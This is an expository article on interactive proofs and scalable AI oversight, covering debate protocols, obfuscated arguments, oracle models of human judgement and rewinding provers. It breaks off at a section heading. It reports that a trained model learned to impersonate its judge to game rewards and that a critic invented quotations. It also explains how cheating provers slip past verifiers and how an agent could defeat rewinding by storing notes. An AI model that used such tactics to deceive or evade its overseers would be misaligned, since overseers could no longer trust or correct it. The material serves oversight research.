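IP is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes everything in coNP, so the claim that a circuit has no violation has an interactive proof. So does the claim that an agent with limited memory will never do anything forbidden, however long it runs.

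The main technique, sum-check, starts by turning a formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Multiplying all the clauses together gives 1 for an assignment that satisfies every clause and 0 for any other, so the sum of this product over all assignments is the number of solutions. To prove that the earlier five-clause formula has no solution, the prover has to show that this sum is 0.

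The product also has a value when the variables are numbers other than 0 and 1. The verifier uses this to replace the variables with random numbers, one at a time:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g(t). It should equal the sum over all the other variables when x1 = t.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total.
3. She picks a random number r and sets x1 = r. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum is g(r).
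4. They do the same for each remaining variable. At the end, the verifier works out the product herself.

If she happens to pick 5, 2 and 3, the exchange goes like this:

| Variable | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | New total to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | t(1 − t)(3 − t) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 | 40 |
| x2 | −(5 − 4t)(5t − 4)(1 + 4t)(3 + t) | 60 − 20 = 40 | 2 | 810 |
| x3 | −162(5t − 4)(1 − 2t) | 648 + 162 = 810 | 3 | 8,910 |

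At (5, 2, 3) the five clauses have the values −3, 11, −5, 6 and 9. Their product is 8,910, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover again claims a total of 0, this time for the formula with three clauses, which has two solutions. The true polynomial for x1 is 1 + t − t². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of t. Unless the verifier picks one of those, the prover is left with another false claim, which she will almost certainly detect in the final calculation. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three parts each, the verifier can do the arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰. She then accepts a false claim with a probability below 1 in 10²⁶.

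The verifier does little work, but the prover has to add up 2⁹⁹ terms to compute the first polynomial directly, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. Sum-check therefore makes up for the lack of a short certificate only if the prover has far more computing power than any real AI.

People also make mistakes when they check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the two conditions to a fallible human verifier. They point out that each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Someone who got each round of a 100-variable sum-check right 99% of the time would get all 100 rounds right only 37% of the time.

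For example, an organiser might check randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 500, each check has a 1/500 chance of finding the problem. The sum-check protocol is much more likely to catch an error, because a false polynomial is wrong at almost every point.

Sum-check needs the whole computation written out, which rules out tasks that depend on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) overcomes this limitation for some tasks with a single prover, but AI safety researchers have mostly studied two competing provers.

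### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument, rather than compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection available.

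To see how powerful this is, the researchers replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and assumed that both debaters play perfectly:

| Statements before H decides | What a win for Alice establishes | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P |
| One, by Alice | There is an x that H accepts | NP |
| Two | There is an x that H accepts whatever y Bob replies with | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
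| A fixed number n | The same, with n alternating choices | Level n of the hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | The same, with polynomially many choices | PSPACE |

They illustrate the last row with the problem of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six. The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice says that four of them are in 0–7 and three are in 8–15. Bob challenges 8–15.
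2. Alice says that one is in 8–11 and two are in 12–15. Bob challenges 12–15.
3. Alice says that one is in 12–13 and one is in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15.
4. Alice says that 15 is the prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

For numbers of up to 100 bits, this takes about 100 challenges instead of 2¹⁰⁰ tests. An overseer could use the same method to check exactly how many violations a policy has. A debate can leave the judge with even less work, since the number of bits she has to inspect only needs to grow logarithmically, according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

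But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, which may require an enormous amount of counting. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in that class. They base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

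### Debating whether a policy is safe

A debate about a behaviour claim can be very short. Alice says that policy M never does anything forbidden. Bob tries to name an input on which it does, and the judge runs M on that input. If Bob could find a violation whenever one existed, his failure to name one would prove M safe, and the judge would need no certificate.

Real debaters can't search that well. For example, Bob couldn't name a violation by the earlier coding agent whose trigger is the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. If the judge decides for Alice whenever Bob names no violation, this agent passes. If the judge decides for Bob whenever he says he is suspicious, he can get safe policies rejected too.

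How much she can learn from Bob's silence depends on how good he is at finding violations. Suppose 10% of policies have a violation and Bob finds it 80% of the time. If he names nothing, the chance that the policy has one falls from 10% to about 2%. If no available model can find violations of that kind, the chance stays at 10%. Rewarding Bob for winning gives him a reason to search harder, but it doesn't help with violations he is unable to find.

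### Doubly efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop the assumption that honest debaters have unlimited computing power. The honest debater must win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with no such limit. The task is a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement. For example, a model might draft a long contract and judge each passage as it goes. A person could check the whole record in principle, but it would take far too long.

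With a debate, the judge doesn't have to:

1. Alice writes out the whole record, step by step.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, taking the earlier results it uses as given.

Bob can't point to a failing step in a correct record, but if the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and he can find it by redoing the computation. By the theorem, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps, while the judge consults human judgement a constant number of times, however large T is. The theorem assumes that the judge can look up parts of the record and question separate copies of the debaters that can't communicate with each other.

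People don't always agree, so a second theorem treats each judgement as a probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one because she estimates that three-quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

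The theorem requires that errors of at most δ in each of these probabilities change the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with T, though it can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants printed in the protocol, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

Both theorems require a record that the honest debater can write out. If a policy has a safety proof a million steps long, doubly efficient debate lets the overseer accept it after checking only the step that Bob disputes. But if no such proof exists and Alice can only show that the policy is safe by testing every 100-bit input, the record would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which is too many to write out.

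### Obfuscated arguments

Alice could avoid writing out the whole record by making claims about large parts of it and giving details only where Bob asks for them, as in the debate about primes. A dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument out of many parts, at least one of which is wrong, so that nobody can find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

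*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on prime numbers, which also works with 8051. Suppose Alice claims that 8051 is prime. She splits the possible factors from 2 to 89 into nine ranges (2–9, 10–19 and so on) and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob challenges the range 80–89, then the number 83, and wins because 83 divides 8051.

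If the number is a 600-digit product of two large primes, Bob can use a fast primality test to learn that one of Alice's ranges contains a factor, but not which one. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

In this case, Bob could show the judge the test instead. In other cases he may have no alternative argument, and then the judge can't tell whether a flaw was well hidden or didn't exist. Obfuscation also arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

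### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the original claim, and Alice named the direction correctly, she earns points in proportion to the difference.
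4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. The points available increase each round.
5. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors of the 600-digit number into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, his error shrinks to about 1 point. So she gains very little from a flaw that neither of them can find.

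The drawback is that a dishonest Bob can attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. To prevent this, the argument has to be stable. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead requires ten subclaims all to be true, ρ is 10. Even if each subclaim has only a 10% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that at least one is wrong.

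An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it. According to the corrected theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. A dishonest Alice earns less on average if Bob can do enough computation. The protocol gives up some usefulness for safety, because an unstable argument may lose even if it is correct.

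The theorem's claim that Bob needs only "comparable" effort is about growth rates. If ρ is 4 and d is 10, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is about one four-millionth. Bob has to keep his errors smaller than that, and the bound on his work grows with the inverse square of the error, which alone contributes a factor of more than 10¹³ to the bound.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues, introduced a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

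Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, but no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be misdescribed, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching an error. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could change whether a majority supports it, and Bob would have to check all 50.

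Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so about ρ^d debates are enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. For ρ = 4 and d = 10, that is about a million debates. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 10²⁰ judgements. This guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the one for prover–estimator debate is an average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

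The paper proves that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use substantially fewer queries. This matters for claims about behaviour. Suppose Alice argues that a policy is safe by splitting its inputs in half and claiming that neither half contains a violation. One violation in either half makes the whole claim false, so ρ is 2 at every split. Reaching single 100-bit inputs takes 100 splits, so ρ^d is 2¹⁰⁰, the same as testing every input. To do better, Alice needs an argument for safety that doesn't go through the inputs one range at a time.

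### Does debate help people judge?

Most experiments on debate have used single questions with known answers, so that researchers could measure how often the judge was right. In a small 2018 experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Experiments with language models in 2024 gave mixed results. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. They also tested consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. As *Confirmation bias* reports, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer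 directly. Some of the benefit that Khan, Hughes and colleagues found may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence, not from judges checking arguments better.

Debate has helped people in more recent studies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. The benefit was larger for people who started with mainstream views (15.2%) than for sceptics (4.7%).

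*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. The increase is substantial, but the final accuracy isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic.

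Combining several people's confidence-weighted votes brought accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself.

### When does debate help a weaker model?

AI judges gained less in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

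Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one copy of a stronger model solves a programming or logic problem, and another copy says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

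| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it. Debate mainly helped by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

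Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one critique. This is encouraging for overseers who want a method that uses few resources, but the experiment gives no evidence that long exchanges help, and debate's theoretical power depends on them.

### Training with debate

A judge's verdicts matter most in training, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

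Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training she did so almost every time. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and didn't collapse afterwards, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him and 77.3% when she trained on the true answers. That stability probably matters more than the extra two points in tasks with no answer key, where nobody would know when to stop training.

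The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. Even with the limit, he eventually almost never conceded that a solution was correct, although one version of his instructions told him to. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

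Another test bears directly on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. The researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the right verdict. He learned only slowly, even though he could learn to recognise correct solutions himself, so knowing the truth wasn't enough to convince this judge.

### How does oversight change as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the overseen model becomes stronger than its overseer. They had models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary, and gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. These ratings, which come from chess, predict that the overseer wins with probability

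1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

where A is the adversary's rating and O is the overseer's. An overseer 400 points behind in a game should win one time in eleven. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model gives the better answer.

In debates on a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. On another set of questions, neither side's general ability made much difference. The researchers also modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. With the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates for overseeing a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

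| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret hostile role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden misbehaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's figure looks the best only because a judge who guesses gets 50%.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to checking a claim about behaviour. The adversary alters a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input, and the overseer has to spot this backdoor by reading the code. More capable adversaries won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and the ones that worked were no harder to spot. The estimate of 10% comes from lines fitted to the results. The actual games were less one-sided, and even the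 strongest adversaries didn't win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers.

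## What happens when the check depends on human judgement?

The definition of FNP requires the efficient checker to be a program. A program can multiply 83 by 97, but nobody has a program that decides whether a contract clause is fair. The sum-check protocol has the same limitation because its verifier is also a program.

### Choosing a fridge

John Wentworth argues that even an ordinary question can fall outside NP. His example is which fridge is best for him according to his own long-term values. To put this question in NP, he would have to write a circuit that tests whether a given fridge is the best one, and he has no idea how to do this. He thinks that even a perfect simulation of himself inside the circuit wouldn't help, because his long-term values differ both from what he says he wants and from what he chooses.

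A commenter agreed that Wentworth couldn't check the answer, but thought "not in NP" was the wrong explanation. Counting the solutions of a formula is probably outside NP, yet anyone can explain how to do it: try every assignment and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe a procedure, however slow, that finds the best fridge for Wentworth. If he could write down a function that quickly gave each fridge a score, the problem would be easy, because he could score every fridge in the shop and buy the one with the highest score. So choosing a fridge only becomes a computational problem once someone supplies a standard, and until then theorems about P and NP don't apply to it.

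The commenter is right, and the distinction affects what would help. A faster computer helps with counting solutions but not with Wentworth's problem. In another of his examples, a paper reports that a certain protein plays a part in inflammation during skull surgery. The standard is clear, since the result is either correct or not, but a reader who has only the paper doesn't have enough evidence to tell reliably which.

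### Treating judgement as an oracle

When theorists can't write a step as a program, they typically model it as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. An algorithm sends the oracle a question and gets an answer in one step, and the theorist counts the questions. The oracle can stand for a person, a laboratory test or a database. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models an AI's work this way, as a computation in which people could judge each step.

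Suppose a program queries the oracle about each of the 1,000 passages in a contract and outputs "yes" if all of them are acceptable. The program is trivial, but running it takes 1,000 human judgements, and the overseer would like to confirm its output with far fewer.

The model makes such questions precise by assuming that the oracle's answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues point out that such protocols treat human judgements as the definition of what is right. If Wentworth is the oracle, a protocol can establish which fridge he would pick when asked, but he doesn't think that is the same as the best one. The overseer also needs the program that determines which questions to ask. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of verifying a task when the overseer has no description of how to do it.

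### Why IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over

A result relativizes if it still holds when every party may consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativize, and the sum-check example shows why. At the end of that exchange, the verifier evaluated the five clauses at the point (5, 2, 3). She could do this because each clause had been rewritten as an arithmetic expression, which has a value for any numbers.

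Suppose one clause is instead "the reviewer approves of the combination x1, x2". The reviewer can judge each of the four combinations of true and false, but not x1 = 5 and x2 = 2. The verifier could fit a polynomial to the four answers and use that. If the reviewer's approval depended on 100 variables, though, the verifier would need 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

A cleverer protocol can't fix this for every oracle. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that with a random oracle, a single prover can no longer convince a polynomial-time verifier of everything in PSPACE. (More precisely, this is true of a randomly chosen oracle with probability 1.)

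The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore holds, as a rule of thumb, that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, except where the verifier is more formal than a person. People resemble oracles because an overseer can ask them questions but can't write them out as a circuit. The team doesn't think relativizing is enough, since giving everyone the same oracle models the limits of human intuition but not the limits of what the AI systems can work out.

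Debate does relativize, because the debaters only put ordinary questions to the judge.

### The limit on a single prover

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that a single prover can't save the verifier many oracle queries in general. ("ROM" stands for random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random but stay fixed once chosen.) For every running time t, some computations of t steps can't be verified with a number of oracle queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the verifier exchanges many messages with the prover, reads long proofs, does a lot of computing herself, and only wants protection from cheating provers with limited computing power.

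The proof uses two oracles that differ in one random place. To see the idea, imagine 1,000 yes/no questions with random answers, and a prover who claims that the number of "yes" answers is even. In fact it is odd. The prover can cheat like this:

1. He picks one of the 1,000 questions at random and pretends that its answer is the opposite of the real one.
2. With that one change, his claim would be true, so he now behaves exactly as an honest prover would.
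3. The verifier puts ten questions to the oracle herself. She has only a 1% chance of asking the one he changed.
4. If she doesn't ask it, everything she sees is what she would see if the claim were true, so she accepts.

The cheat takes almost no extra work, which is why assuming a weak prover doesn't help.

Human judgements, however, aren't random. Someone who approves a clause will probably approve a nearly identical one, and a protocol could use such patterns if they were known. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but not methods that rely on assumptions about the task or the answers.

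### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues assume that the task's computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are changed. Suppose a program asks 10,000 reviewers whether they approve of a proposal and reports whether more than half do. If 7,000 approve, someone would have to change 2,000 answers to alter the result, so on this input the computation tolerates changes to just under 20% of the answers.

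The simplest of their protocols to describe works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question with its answer.
2. She sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from changing any entry later.
3. She proves that the computation outputs "yes" when it uses the answers on this list. This step involves no human judgement, so existing proof systems can handle it.
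4. The overseer picks some entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the overseer puts those questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

Because the computation is robust, a list of answers that produces "yes" when the true output is "no" must contain more than a fraction ε of false answers. The overseer therefore has a good chance of finding one by checking answers at random. If 1% of the answers are false, q random checks miss them all with probability 0.99^q, so about 110 checks find a false answer with probability 2/3. The paper uses 2/ε checks, which is 200 when ε is 1%, and these miss every false answer at most 14% of the time. The overseer would need about 1,400 checks to reduce the chance of missing them all to one in a million.

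As with the rule of three, the number of checks an overseer needs doesn't depend on the length of the list, so a million human judgements take about as many as ten thousand.

The paper has four protocols, and the resources they need are listed below without constant factors and most logarithmic factors. The input has length n, the full computation asks ℓ oracle questions, and that computation's longest chain of steps has length D. The questions are grouped into d levels, and each may depend on answers from earlier levels. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

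| Assumption | Cheating prover's computing power | Overseer's oracle queries | Rounds | Overseer's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions independent of earlier answers | Unlimited | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with questions that may depend on earlier answers | Unlimited | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| The same | Polynomial | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
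| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial | 1 | Logarithmic | n |

The first two protocols need fewer human judgements but can still use a lot of computer time. The overseer's computing time grows with εℓ multiplied by D, and εℓ is 10,000 for a million questions with ε = 1%. The third protocol avoids this growth by relying on cryptography.

### Is human judgement robust?

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, since people make mistakes and a result that changes when a few answers change wouldn't mean much. This is reasonable for a survey, but less convincing for a contract in which a single clause gives the company away, because the answer about that clause changes the result and is the one the client most needs.

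They also suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works against honest mistakes but does little against a prover who chooses which answers to falsify. Suppose eleven people judge each of the 1,000 passages, giving 11,000 answers. To hide one bad passage, the prover has to falsify only six of its eleven answers. The overseer would need to check about 2,000 answers at random to have a two-thirds chance of finding one of the six, which is twice the number of questions needed to ask about every passage once. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number the prover has to falsify.

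Another practical difficulty is that the theory lets the honest prover consult the oracle for every question. If the oracle is a person, an AI that did this would save no human work, so it would have to predict what people would say. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, an honest AI would get through 110 checks without a mismatch only a third of the time. At 99.9%, it would get through about 90% of the time. The overseer could allow a few mismatches, but she would then need more checks to tell honest errors from lies. The paper lists as an open question which realistic oversight tasks satisfy its assumption.

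### Oracles with a pattern

The fourth protocol replaces the robustness assumption with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. For example, if the oracle answers any number z with 3z + 1 and the computation queries it on 2, 5 and 10, the true answers are 7, 16 and 31. The prover describes the queries with the polynomial G(i) = i² + 1, which gives 2, 5 and 10 for i = 1, 2 and 3, and the answers with F(i) = 3i² + 4.

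The overseer picks a random number, say 50. The prover reports that G(50) = 2,501 and F(50) = 7,504. The overseer asks the oracle about 2,501, gets 7,504, and accepts. If the prover had claimed that the third answer was 30 instead of 31, she would have had to use a different polynomial for F. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of i, so one random query would almost certainly expose her. (The real protocol makes the prover commit to both polynomials first, and does the arithmetic in a very large finite number system.)

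This protocol can check that every answer on a list is right, however long the list, even if the result depends on all of them. But the oracle also has to answer a question that did not come up in the computation. If a contract has 1,000 passages, a person who can judge passages 2 and 5 cannot judge passage 2,501, because it doesn't exist. A database is more suitable, because a standard construction extends its entries to a low-degree polynomial. Even then, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the overseer trusts has to have processed the whole database. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might eventually describe some human judgements.

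### Rewinding the prover

In an ordinary interactive proof, the prover remembers what the verifier has already asked. An overseer who runs an AI on her own computer can prevent this by saving its state and restoring it before each question. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to build a protocol for robust computations.

Suppose the prover claims to have a list of a million answers. The overseer asks for entry 17, restores the prover to its earlier state, and asks for entry 402. The prover's second reply can't depend on her first question. Its saved state already determines its answer for every entry, as if it had written down the whole list in advance, so the overseer no longer needs a cryptographic fingerprint to stop it from changing the list.

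According to their theorem, the overseer reads the program once. After that, the time she needs for each check depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, but hardly at all on the length of the computation. She needs about 1/ε oracle queries. The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the length of the computation. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can get a wrong output accepted with probability at most 1/3, and 26 runs reduce this to less than one in a trillion.

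Avoiding cryptography may be more valuable now than it used to be. Guan and colleagues cite an October 2026 preprint that gives a subexponential attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, assuming the AI-discovered results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis are correct. The efficient protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* rely on other assumptions, but AI might find weaknesses in those too.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the overseer doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a shared file or send a message to another system could leave itself a note about the previous question. So the overseer has to control everything the agent can reach, which is easier when the model only answers questions than when it browses the web.

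### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task adapted from the 2018 debate experiment. The oracle is a small classifier that predicts which digit an image shows from six of its pixels. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs "yes" if it predicts a given digit, such as 5, for more than half of the sets.

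The researchers varied the number of oracle questions from 2⁸ to 2²⁶, which is about 67 million. They set the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in 2⁴⁰, and obtained these median results:

| Oracle questions in the full computation | Overseer's oracle queries | Overseer's time, compared with running the computation | Prover's time, compared with running the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
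| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2²⁰ | 76 | 4.0 times | 65 times |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries stayed almost constant because the computations were very robust, with a typical ε of about 0.31. With ε = 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries. The overseer's computing time looks poor for small computations partly because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was only a table lookup. If a person took a minute to give each answer, the number of queries would matter far more than the computing time.

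The researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They used only images for which the smallest computation was right and had an ε of at least 1/8. They also note that an overseer could have estimated the majority without a prover by asking the classifier about roughly as many random sets of pixels. The protocol is useful only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers or uses them to decide what to ask next, and this one did neither. They did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a large model's state takes time to copy.

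The protocol confirms what most of the classifier's answers are, but it doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, which are common with only six pixels. An overseer who uses human judgement as the oracle gets the same kind of guarantee.

### Signed answers and private data

Sometimes the overseer isn't allowed to see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights without reading the medical records an AI used to assess the worker. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a prover can convince a verifier of such a claim while revealing nothing else about the data.

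When the check depends on human judgement, a prover generally can't convince a verifier that a solution is correct while keeping it secret, even if the verifier does as much work as the full computation. The proof uses reasoning similar to this example from drug discovery. To confirm a laboratory result about a secret molecule, the verifier has to submit the molecule to the laboratory, which requires knowing its structure. If she never consults the laboratory, a cheating prover can invent the results. The same impossibility applies to debate.

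This obstacle disappears if the oracle, such as a doctor or laboratory, digitally signs each question together with its answer. A program can then check the signature without asking the oracle again. Because the claim "I have signed answers that make this computation output 'yes'" can be checked without the oracle, standard cryptographic proofs can establish the claim quickly and privately.

Chiesa and colleagues point out that signatures also allow a new method of oversight that needs neither a robust computation nor an honest opponent. An AI could use it to prove that reviewers approved all 1,000 passages of a contract. But the reviewers would have to judge and sign every passage, since the AI can't substitute predictions for their signatures. The method therefore saves work for whoever relies on the reviewers, but not for the reviewers themselves.

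### Was every action acceptable?

These results suggest a problem for claims about an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent took a million actions last month, and only people can tell whether an action was acceptable. The claim "every action was acceptable" is false if even one action was bad. The computation that checks this claim is clearly not robust, because a prover can hide a single bad action by lying only about how people would judge that action. An overseer who checks actions at random, without repeats, would need to check about 667,000 to have a two-thirds chance of finding the bad one.

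If more than 1% of the actions were bad, she would have the same chance with 110 checks. But she could do that by sampling the log herself, so the prover adds little when the computation only counts answers, as in the experiment with digits. A single untrusted prover and a few spot-checks can't establish that there were no bad actions. An opponent in a debate could point to a bad action if it knew which one it was, or a trusted reviewer could sign off each action. In both cases, someone else must have found or examined the action she would otherwise miss.

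All of these protocols also check the output of one computation on one input, which here is last month's log. Next month's actions will be a different input, so a proof about the old log doesn't guarantee anything about them.

### When people share a mistake

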